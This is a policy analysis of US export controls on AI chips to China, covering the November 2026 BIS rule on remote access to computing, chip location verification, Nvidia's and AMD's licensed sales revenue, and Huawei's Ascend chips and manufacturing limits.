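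The admitted and alleged quantities in the American cases total tens of thousands of chips at most. The estimates may be too high, but it is more likely that the authorities have caught only a small part of the trade, because prosecutors have to prove that a particular person wilfully broke the law, and much of the evidence is abroad.

### Why Chinese companies could rent the chips

BIS concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. It reasoned that the customer receives the results of a calculation but not the machine. There were exceptions. In May 2025, for example, BIS warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew a customer would use the computing to train a model for weapons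 of mass destruction or military intelligence.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that large data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that most of what the newspaper described was a system the US government had chosen. The legal history supports this argument for rented computing, since BIS had 17 years to withdraw its opinion.

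Chinese-headquartered companies needed a licence to buy chips for their foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the decision in May 2025 not to enforce President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule raised questions about whether Chinese AI companies had acquired Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that the licence requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision had never applied to it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig comments that the decision was narrower than some companies may have assumed.

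The guidance also allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using their chips until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, points out that the guidance did not define the term. An operator that had bought chips for a Chinese parent could not tell whether it was covered.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) blocked much of barred users' access to rented computing with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipments.

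The rule controls the chips used to provide rented computing, but does not treat renting itself as an export. A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

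An H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so a data centre crosses the threshold when it provides 759 of them to such companies. It would also cross with about 334 B200s or between 200 and 225 B300s. That many B300s would fill only about three of Nvidia's largest racks.

The threshold is low for a company that wants to train a leading model, but not negligible. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, 2.7 times the threshold, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. With 758 chips of the same speed, the number that would meet the threshold, the run would have taken about five months instead of two.

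It is less clear whose computing counts. Suppose a data centre rents 100 H200s to each of ten unrelated Chinese start-ups, which together exceed the threshold although none comes near it alone. Morrison Foerster describes a limit on computing for "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, which suggests a combined total, while the Wiley note refers to computing for "an entity", which suggests a separate limit for each customer. The combined reading fits the rule's purpose better, because separate limits would not cap the total computing a data centre could rent to Chinese companies.

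Several other provisions make the control harder to avoid:

- The threshold covers "linked data centers" as one. These are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay below it by dividing one cluster between two buildings.
- A change of use counts. If a data centre bought chips for local customers and later gives Chinese companies more than the threshold, it needs a licence then, even if it took no part in the original export.
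- There is no minimum American content. BIS normally leaves out foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but that exception does not apply here.

A data centre that already provided this much computing to such companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This wording reflects the limits of BIS's power. When an operator continues an existing service, nothing is shipped and nobody's use changes, so BIS may have no new transaction to license. It can still refuse to let the operator buy more chips, which is a serious threat to a company that plans to grow but a much weaker one to an operator that has all the chips it wants.

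The exemption for commercial recommender systems may be hard to police. A social media company can train a recommender and a language model on the same rented chips, and the operator may not be able to see which one is running.

### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand appear in the smuggling cases.

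Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. The exemption does not cover the rental threshold. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in Malaysia without a country licence, but its supplier still needs a licence if the supplier knows the site will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to Chinese companies.

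BIS said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It listed import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system as possible consequences. The prospect of these penalties gives Malaysia and Singapore a reason to police the trade themselves, though it may annoy governments whose help BIS needs for inspections.

The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS removed the framework's controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, along with several licence exceptions. It also restored the older licence requirements for countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, which include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

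Like the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, the November rule uses licences to control chips going to friendly countries. But the AI Diffusion Rule started with a worldwide licence requirement and then made exceptions, whereas the November rule names five countries and otherwise depends on who uses the data centre.

### Objections from data centres and their suppliers

Operators' practical objections mostly concern the threshold and how linked sites are counted. Cloud companies connect their data centres so that one can take over when another fails, and on a broad reading most of a company's sites could count as one. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027.

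Oracle and other American cloud companies argued in early 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule, by requiring licences for friendly countries, would push customers towards Chinese suppliers. That argument is weaker against the November rule, which exempts American companies from the five-country requirement. Local operators in Malaysia or Singapore have more reason to object, since they need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same country can install without one.

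Suppliers have already gone further than the rule requires. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia chips now refuse to supply "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI computing, if they will rent any of it to Chinese companies. Nvidia previously let customers rent up to half their chips to Chinese companies. Under that limit, an operator with 20,000 H200s could have rented 10,000 to them, 13 times what the rule now allows without a licence.

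The caution makes commercial sense, because a seller gains little from a small Chinese tenant and risks a penalty if the tenant grows. Thousands of B300s, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, have come up for resale, and B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. Nanos and colleagues add that banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects, and that Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers in South-East Asia that they cannot ship servers already on order. China has threatened countermeasures.

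### Was the earlier renting legal?

Operators also worry about deals they made before the rule. Morrison Foerster writes that in the rule BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access.

The dispute is probably over what it means to supply a chip "for" a Chinese company. BIS used that word in May when it restated the 2023 licence requirement. If a Malaysian operator ordered 10,000 chips because one Chinese tenant had signed a contract for all of them, BIS could argue that the chips were for the tenant from the start, even though the operator owned them. The operator could answer that it sold only computing, which BIS had said twice was outside its rules.

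The operator has the better argument in an ordinary rental, because companies should be able to rely on an agency's published position. BIS's case is stronger if the tenant chose the hardware, paid for it in advance and controlled access to it, because the operator then looks more like a caretaker than a cloud company. Civil penalties could be large, and BIS can generally impose them for five years after a violation without proving intent.

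### Visits and customer checks

BIS officials can visit a buyer to see whether the chips are there and who is using them. The agency typically completes more than a thousand of these end-use checks a year, but they cover every kind of controlled product. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS had only one export control officer for South-East Asia and Australia. The agency later lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, and the November rule will bring more applications from this region.

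In China, BIS also needs the commerce ministry's cooperation to visit a company. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can put a company on a warning list if the company's government blocks a check for 60 days, and can start moving it to the Entity List after 60 more. This threat worked better when BIS was regularly adding Chinese companies to the Entity List than during the long pause in additions in 2025 and 2026.

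A visit can confirm that the chips are in their racks, but it provides little evidence of who has used them over the network. For that, BIS depends on the data centre to screen its customers, and applicants for H200 licences already have to list certain remote users.

Screening works fairly well for a large company that rents under its own name. It is harder when a customer buys through a reseller or has recently moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, because the operator must then trace the ultimate parent, often from private company records. BIS proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of all foreign customers and report large AI training runs, but it does not appear to have finalised the proposal. The November rule requires data centres and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership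 or control.

### Checking a chip's location

Location verification could make it much easier to detect a chip that has moved. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, however good its connection.

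A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method can still fail if someone extracts the key or disconnects the chip. BIS could at least use a chip's failure to reply to decide where to send its few inspectors, although some legitimate owners also keep their machines off the internet.

This timing method would help less with licensed H200s in China. The timing server could distinguish a data centre in Shanghai from a laboratory in Beijing only if it were fairly close to one of them, and the Chinese government is unlikely to allow an American server on its territory. The method also cannot identify remote users, so it would not stop barred users from renting computing power.

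The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

Nvidia opposes compulsory controls in its hardware. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who discovered one could use it against every customer. That argument is strong against a remote off switch but much weaker against a location check, which only requires the chip to sign a number and cannot stop the chip from working. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed location software that data-centre owners can choose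 to install. This optional tool helps honest owners find missing chips, but smugglers would not install it.

China's objection could matter more for licensed sales. Its internet regulator cited American proposals for tracking features when it summoned Nvidia over the H20. If Congress made such features compulsory, Beijing would have a reason to refuse the H200 again. Beijing cannot block Nvidia's sales to Malaysia or Thailand, where a location check would be most useful.

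### Rented computing inside the United States

The November rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a chip that Nvidia delivers to a data centre in Texas. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American authorities can inspect such a site and order it to stop, which they cannot do in Johor, but a Chinese developer could still train the same model at the US site.

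The Remote Access Security Act would address this by giving BIS express power over remote access to chips, wherever they are. It would also give the November rule a firmer legal basis, since BIS would no longer have to describe a new rental contract as a change in a chip's use. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by 4 December, when Nanos and colleagues still listed it as forthcoming legislation.

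## Counting what the licences earned Nvidia and AMD

Licensed AI chips earned Nvidia less than $3.4 billion in China between August 2025 and October 2026. The H20 alone brought in $4.6 billion in about ten weeks at the start of 2025, before it needed a licence. AMD has sold much less than Nvidia, though licensed sales made up a larger share of AMD's revenue in its best quarter.

### Nvidia's sales by quarter

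The table covers data-centre chips that needed a US licence at the time or soon afterwards. It leaves out gaming cards and other products that Nvidia sells in China without a licence. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H20, H100 and H200.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue ($ billion) | Sales of these chips to China ($ billion) | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 27 April 2025 | 44.1 | 4.6 (H20) | 10.4% |
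| 27 July 2025 | 46.7 | None | 0% |
| 26 October 2025 | 57.0 | About 0.05 (H20) | 0.1% |
| 25 January 2026 | About 68.1 | Little or none | About 0% |
| 26 April 2026 | 81.6 | None from H200 licences | 0% |
| 26 July 2026 | 96.2 | Less than 0.9 (H200) | Under 1% |
| 25 October 2026 | 115.8 | 2.4 (licensed Hopper chips) | 2.1% |

The January 2026 total comes from subtracting the next quarter's $13.5 billion rise, given in *Nvidia (NVDA) Q1 2027 Earnings Transcript* (2026). MarketBeat (2026) reports that the US government had approved H200 licences by May 2026, but Nvidia had earned nothing from them.

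### What the H20 restriction cost

After the April 2025 letter, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it could no longer sell and for supplies it had already promised to buy. The charge cut its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from 71.3% to 61.0%. Nvidia was also unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next, according to *NVIDIA Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Together, these lost sales equal about 12% of the company's revenue in the two quarters.

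Adding the charge to the forgone sales would count some of the same chips twice. The charge is money Nvidia spent or committed, while the forgone sales are what customers would have paid.

That summer, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million, or 4%, of the charge (Nvidia (2025)).

The return of licences in August 2025 made little difference. Nvidia had shipped nothing under them by its earnings call at the end of that month (*Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025)). According to VectorShift, which summarises earnings calls, Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political obstacles eased. It sold about $50 million. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China (*Nvidia Q3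 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025)).

### AMD's smaller but weightier sales

AMD took a charge of about $800 million for the MI308 in the quarter to June 2025. That was 10% of its $7.7 billion revenue, almost the same proportion as Nvidia's charge, and it pushed AMD into an operating loss.

AMD recovered far more of its money. In the last quarter of 2025, it sold $390 million of MI308 chips to China, nearly 4% of its $10.3 billion revenue. It also reversed about $360 million, or 45%, of the charge. This made the quarter look unusually profitable, because AMD had already counted the cost of those chips in June. In February 2026 it forecast only about $100 million of MI308 sales to China for the next quarter.

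The MI325X could matter much more to AMD. At an assumed $10,000 each, the 300,000 that BIS had approved by May 2026 would be worth $3 billion, or about 9% of AMD's 2025 revenue. Nvidia's approved chips would be worth $15.7 billion at $27,000 each, but that is about 4% of its revenue in the four quarters to October 2026. It is unclear whether AMD has delivered any MI325Xs to China.

### The halt in November 2026

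Nvidia's licensed sales were growing when it stopped them. Kress announced the halt to investors on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) notes that she was interim chief executive after Jensen Huang stepped down.

Kress's forecast alone would have been weak evidence that shipments had halted. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, with none from data-centre computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). But Nvidia (2026) had also assumed no such revenue in August, when it forecast $108 billion for the quarter to October, and it then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China. Those sales made up nearly a third of the revenue above forecast. In November, however, Kress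 also said that shipments had ended, which she had not said in August.

Nvidia may have stopped sending chips because China had not approved their import. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland.

Nvidia's leaders may also have become more cautious. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) takes this view of the new management, and links to a report that the board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the new chair, Harvey Jones, on how "national security dynamics" were changing Nvidia's market. Neither article shows that caution caused the halt, but with so many chips already in Hong Kong,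 stopping would have cost Nvidia little in the short term.

### How many chips $2.4 billion buys

Nvidia did not disclose how many chips accounted for the $2.4 billion. The table estimates the number by dividing that sum by each of four reported prices, converting yuan at the rate Caixin used, about 6.7 to the dollar.

| Price per H200 | Where the price comes from | Number of chips | Share of Nvidia's 579,868 approved |
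|---:|---|---:|---:|
| $27,000 | Nvidia's asking price, late 2025 | 89,000 | 15% |
| $28,100 | One-eighth of Nvidia's price for an eight-chip module, late 2025 | 85,000 | 15% |
| $65,600 | University purchase in China, October 2026 | 37,000 | 6% |
| $112,500 | One-eighth of an eight-chip server offered in China, October 2026 | 21,000 | 4% |

The two lower prices are the better guide because they are Nvidia's own. The university price, from EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), probably includes a reseller's profit. The highest price, which AsiaOne attributes to one unnamed person, is for a whole server on the unofficial market. Nvidia said in August that it could not pass the US import duty on to its Chinese customers, so it had probably not raised its own price much.

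The best estimate is therefore 85,000 to 90,000 chips. The true number would be lower if the $2.4 billion included networking equipment, and higher if it included some of the cheaper H20s. Even if the previous quarter's sales are added, the total would be less than 122,000 chips at $27,000 each, about a fifth of the number BIS had approved for Nvidia by May.

If each sale had the costs estimated earlier, Nvidia would have earned $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion on 89,000 H200s after production costs and duty, depending on the customs value. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter, so licensed sales contributed about 2% of that.

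### Approvals, orders, deliveries and revenue

Reports about the H200 often quote very different numbers because they measure different stages of a sale:

- An approval is the most that BIS will let a company export (nearly 580,000 chips for Nvidia by May 2026).
- An order is a customer's request, which may depend on permission from two governments (more than 2 million H200s around the end of 2025).
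- A delivery puts chips in the buyer's hands (about 10,000 for each of several large companies by November 2026).
- Revenue is what Nvidia records when its direct customer takes control of the product (probably fewer than 90,000 chips in the latest quarter).

Nvidia can record revenue before the end user receives the chips, because its direct customer is often a server maker or distributor. If a server maker takes 20,000 H200s in September and delivers the finished servers to ByteDance in December, Nvidia records the sale in September. Nvidia reportedly asked Chinese buyers to pay in full in advance, but an advance payment does not count as revenue until the customer takes control of the chips.

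The Hong Kong stockpile is hard to reconcile with these numbers. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would have brought in $16.2 billion, but Nvidia reported less than $3.3 billion of licensed sales in the two quarters to October. If the stockpile is that large, Nvidia probably still owns most of it. Its accounts are consistent with that, since the chips would have cost roughly $4 billion to make and the company held $31.6 billion of inventory in July. But 600,000 is more than BIS had approved for Nvidia by May, so either BIS approved more later or the estimate, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

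### Making chips before the licence arrives

Nvidia has to start making a chip long before it knows whether it can sell the chip in China. In August 2025, Nvidia said that going from starting a wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, to a finished rack of servers took about 12 months, according to VectorShift. Licensing the H200 took more than half a year. If Nvidia had waited for a licence before starting production, a Chinese customer could have waited 18 months for its chips.

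Starting early avoids that delay but puts Nvidia's money at risk. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, well within one production cycle. A licence can also expire, BIS can revoke it, or Beijing can refuse the import. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong passed through the United States first, Nvidia may also have paid $1 billion to $4 billion in duty on chips it has not sold.

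These risks are small relative to Nvidia's total purchasing. secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026. A smaller company would find it much harder to hold several billion dollars of chips while waiting for two governments to decide.

Unsold chips also become outdated. Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that its new Vera Rubin system produces 30 times as much output per megawatt as its Grace Blackwell Ultra system, which is newer than the H200. That figure is a seller's best case and a poor guide to ordinary use, but even a much smaller advantage would matter to a data centre that is short of electricity. Vera Rubin earned nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*. That is about eight times Nvidia's licensed sales to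 China in the same quarter.

By the end of October 2026, sellers in China were asking about three times as much for a server with eight H200 chips as a year earlier, AsiaOne reports, because buyers could not get enough chips through authorised channels. Most of that increase goes to intermediaries, while Nvidia waits for permission to sell its own stock of H200s.

Products that need no US licence remove part of this risk. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US export limits, at a total list price of over $35 billion. That is nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales in its latest quarter. But the orders may not be filled, since Beijing made companies cancel orders for a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D, in September 2025. If Nvidia classes the new cards as data-centre computing products,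 its forecast includes no sales of them in China before late January 2027.

### Has Nvidia lost a $50 billion market?

According to VectorShift, Huang estimated in November 2025 that China could be worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia if it could sell more competitive data-centre products there. That is plausible as a measure of demand. Nvidia's actual and missed sales of the H20, a chip with deliberately limited performance, came to about $15 billion in the first half of its 2025–26 financial year, or $30 billion a year. The 2 million H200s on order around the end of 2025 would have cost $54 billion.

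It is much less convincing as an estimate of what US export controls cost Nvidia. American licences were available for the H20 from August 2025 and for the H200 in 2026, but Chinese buyers bought only a small fraction of what those licences allowed. From then on, Beijing's decisions limited sales at least as much as Washington's.

Nvidia has also grown quickly without China. Its revenue outside its licensed sales to China rose by about $18 billion between the July and October quarters of 2026, more than the $12.5 billion a quarter that a market of $50 billion a year would bring in.

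Nvidia may have lost revenue overall despite its growth elsewhere, depending on whether it could have made extra chips for China. In August 2026 it said that customers' forecasts pointed to its business doubling in the next financial year, but that limited supply would hold growth to about 70%. Based on its expected revenue for this year, the difference is about $127 billion of demand that it cannot meet, more than twice Huang's estimate for China. With supply this short, a new chip made for China would often replace one that Nvidia could have sold elsewhere, usually at a better margin, since Nvidia says its licensed Hopper sales lower its average margin.

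This is in tension with Nvidia's argument against the GAIN AI Act that sales to China do not deprive American customers of chips. Both positions can be true for chips already in storage, but they are much harder to reconcile for chips Nvidia has yet to make.

The loss in 2025 was more clearly real, because Nvidia had already made or ordered H20s that few buyers outside China wanted. If supply catches up with demand, Nvidia will again be unable to replace lost Chinese sales elsewhere. Nvidia expects the shortage to last until at least January 2028.

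## Judging the effect on Chinese chip makers

When Nvidia's licensed sales to China collapsed in 2025, Chinese chip makers took over part of the market. Huawei, the largest of them, shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44%. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports these figures from the research firm IDC. People disagree about how much US export controls caused the shift, and whether more American sales would have slowed it.

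### What each side predicts

Jensen Huang argues that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). David Sacks similarly argued that selling American chips keeps Chinese developers on Nvidia's software and gives Huawei less reason to catch up. If they are right, Chinese chip makers should gain ground when American chips leave the market and lose it when they return.

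Critics of the sales reply that Beijing supports domestic chips whatever Washington does, and that production limits Chinese chip makers more than demand does. McGuire calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei could not come close to Nvidia's output even if it built a hundred times as many chips. If the critics are right, we would expect Beijing to restrict American chips even when Washington allows them, and Chinese makers to sell everything they produce without meeting demand.

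### Chips shipped and money earned

| Company | Shipped in 2025 | Share | Shipped in first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 2% | about 60,000 | 3% |

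The 2026 figures for the four smaller companies are IDC's percentages multiplied by a total of about 2 million chips, which is calculated from Nvidia's chip count and market share. The 2025 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, which credits them to the research firm TrendForce in one place and to the Chinese news site Guancha in another. They fit IDC's numbers better than they fit TrendForce's. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce put foreign suppliers' combined share of China's AI server market at only 34% in 2025 and forecast 21% for 2026.

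Other estimates differ even more. The investment bank Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 66% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, and expected 8% in 2026. Huang said in May 2026 that it was zero, and *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, says the same of all US chip companies.

Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as an Nvidia AI chip. Nvidia had earned nothing from its H200 licences by May 2026, and its revenue from licensed sales in the quarter to 26 July would have covered the price of at most 33,000 H200s. Nearly all of IDC's 678,000 chips must therefore be something other than licensed H200s, such as weaker cards that need no licence, older stock or smuggled chips. IDC did not say which products it counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia's 34% share is reasonable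 evidence that Chinese companies still use its products, but a poor measure of what the licences allowed in.

ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports a claim by Huawei's Eric Xu that the company's Ascend AI accelerators now outsell Nvidia in China. The same uncertainty affects this claim. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 contradicts it, but Xu could still be right if he left out smuggled chips and graphics cards, or if Huawei has overtaken Nvidia since June.

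Chinese makers have replaced the chips that Nvidia no longer supplies, but total supply has not grown. China received about 4 million accelerators in 2025, an average of 2 million per half-year, and about 2 million in the first half of 2026. Huawei replaced only part of Nvidia's lost shipments. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

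Revenue is harder to compare. Huawei is unlisted and does not report Ascend sales separately. Cambricon, which is listed, told shareholders in January 2026 to expect 2025 revenue of 11 to 12 billion yuan, nine to ten times the 2024 figure. Divided by the estimated 116,000 chips shipped, that is roughly 100,000 yuan ($14,000) per chip, a plausible price, so the shipment estimate is probably about right. Hygon's revenue is a weaker measure of AI chip sales because it also includes ordinary server processors. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reports that Biren, a smaller designer, had revenue of $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, nearly 21 times as much as a year earlier.

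### How the Ascend 950 compares

Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two main versions. The 950PR suits reading prompts, while the 950DT, which has faster memory, suits generating answers and training. The speeds and 950DT memory figures below are from *How DeepSeek V4 and Huawei Ascend 950 Redefined China’s AI Chip Landscape*, on the developer site BestHub. The 950PR's bandwidth is from Huawei's 2025 roadmap. All of these figures are less certain than those in Nvidia's datasheets.

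| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory (GB) | Maximum power (watts) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 96 | 400 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 6,200 | up to 1,600 | 112–128 | reportedly about 600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 4,000 | 144 | no reliable figure |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | 141 | 700 |

On paper, Huawei's 950DT matches the H20's memory bandwidth and has more than three times its TPP. The H200 has about twice the 950DT's TPP and 20% more bandwidth. Selling H20s in late 2026 would therefore do little to keep Chinese developers from switching to Huawei's chips, except where Huawei cannot deliver. Selling H200s could still give them a reason to stay with Nvidia.

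The H200 also does about twice as much arithmetic per watt as the 950PR. As Cottier and Bye (2026) point out in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, this matters less in China than elsewhere because the country has plenty of electricity.

Huawei's 950 has a TPP a third lower than that of its previous chip, the 910C, which McGuire took as a possible sign that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips in China. The drop is less serious than it looks, because the 950 can process 8-bit floating-point numbers directly and the 910C cannot. The 910C has about 80% of the H100's TPP, which means roughly 790 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while the 950 can do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A company whose model uses the 8-bit format could therefore get more work from the newer chip.

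McGuire also expected Huawei to have nothing better than the H200 until the Ascend 960 arrived in late 2027. Huawei has since brought forward one version, the 960DT. It should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. With a planned TPP of about 16,000, the 960 would roughly match the H200's arithmetic performance and have twice its memory bandwidth. Buyers may have to wait longer for large quantities.

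### Why Huawei cannot make enough chips

An Ascend chip passes through three stages, and Huawei loses potential output at each of them.

The first difficulty is printing the circuits. Since 2020, US rules have stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, so Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The most advanced factories print fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which it may not sell to China. SMIC has to use older machines that print coarser lines, so it exposes the same layer several times to get finer ones. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls the process "highly inefficient". McGuire describes SMIC as stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020.

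The second stage is sorting the usable chips from the faulty ones. A simple model of the usable share, or yield, is:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

AI chips are especially prone to defects because they are large. A silicon wafer has room for about 90 dies of 600 square millimetres. With one defect per 10 square centimetres, about 50 of them (55%) work. Doubling the number of defects cuts that to about 27 (30%). These figures are illustrative, as SMIC keeps its own secret.

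Huawei can sell some imperfect dies as a slower model by switching off the faulty parts. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that only a fraction of Ascend 950 dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei therefore sorts both into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors, whereas Nvidia grades only the processors. This is why the 950 has so many variants, and why a count of chips shipped overstates the computing power buyers receive.

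The third stage is adding memory. In December 2024 the United States put export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), nearly all of which came from two South Korean companies and Micron. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked memory. A 910C uses two dies, so Huawei would have had enough dies for up to 750,000 chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) notes that Huawei has since developed its own HBM. That reduces its dependence on imports, but Shan and Patel's account of substandard stacks suggests that good memory is still scarce.

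Huawei shipped 812,000 accelerators in 2025, twice the 400,000 in McGuire's main scenario and just above the 800,000 in his aggressive one. In the first half of 2026 it was on course for more than 1.1 million a year, slightly above his main forecast of 1 million. His wider conclusion still holds, because he calculated that even in the aggressive scenario Huawei would make only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 4%.

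It is also unclear how many of those chips SMIC made. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million Ascend dies for a company that was secretly buying for Huawei, in breach of US rules. At two dies per accelerator, that is enough for 1.5 million accelerators, more than Huawei shipped in 2025 and the first half of 2026 combined. Some of Huawei's growth may therefore be due mostly to a failure to enforce the controls, rather than to protected demand or Chinese manufacturing. The Ascend 950 is a new design that cannot use those dies, so its sales will be a much better test of what SMIC can do.

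Huawei said at its annual conference in September 2026 that it cannot meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad. Huawei's admission is good evidence for McGuire's side, because a company that wants to look like a rival to Nvidia has little reason to advertise a shortage. The shortage also weakens Huang's claim in the short run, because if Huawei already sells every chip it can make, keeping Nvidia out cannot increase the number it sells.

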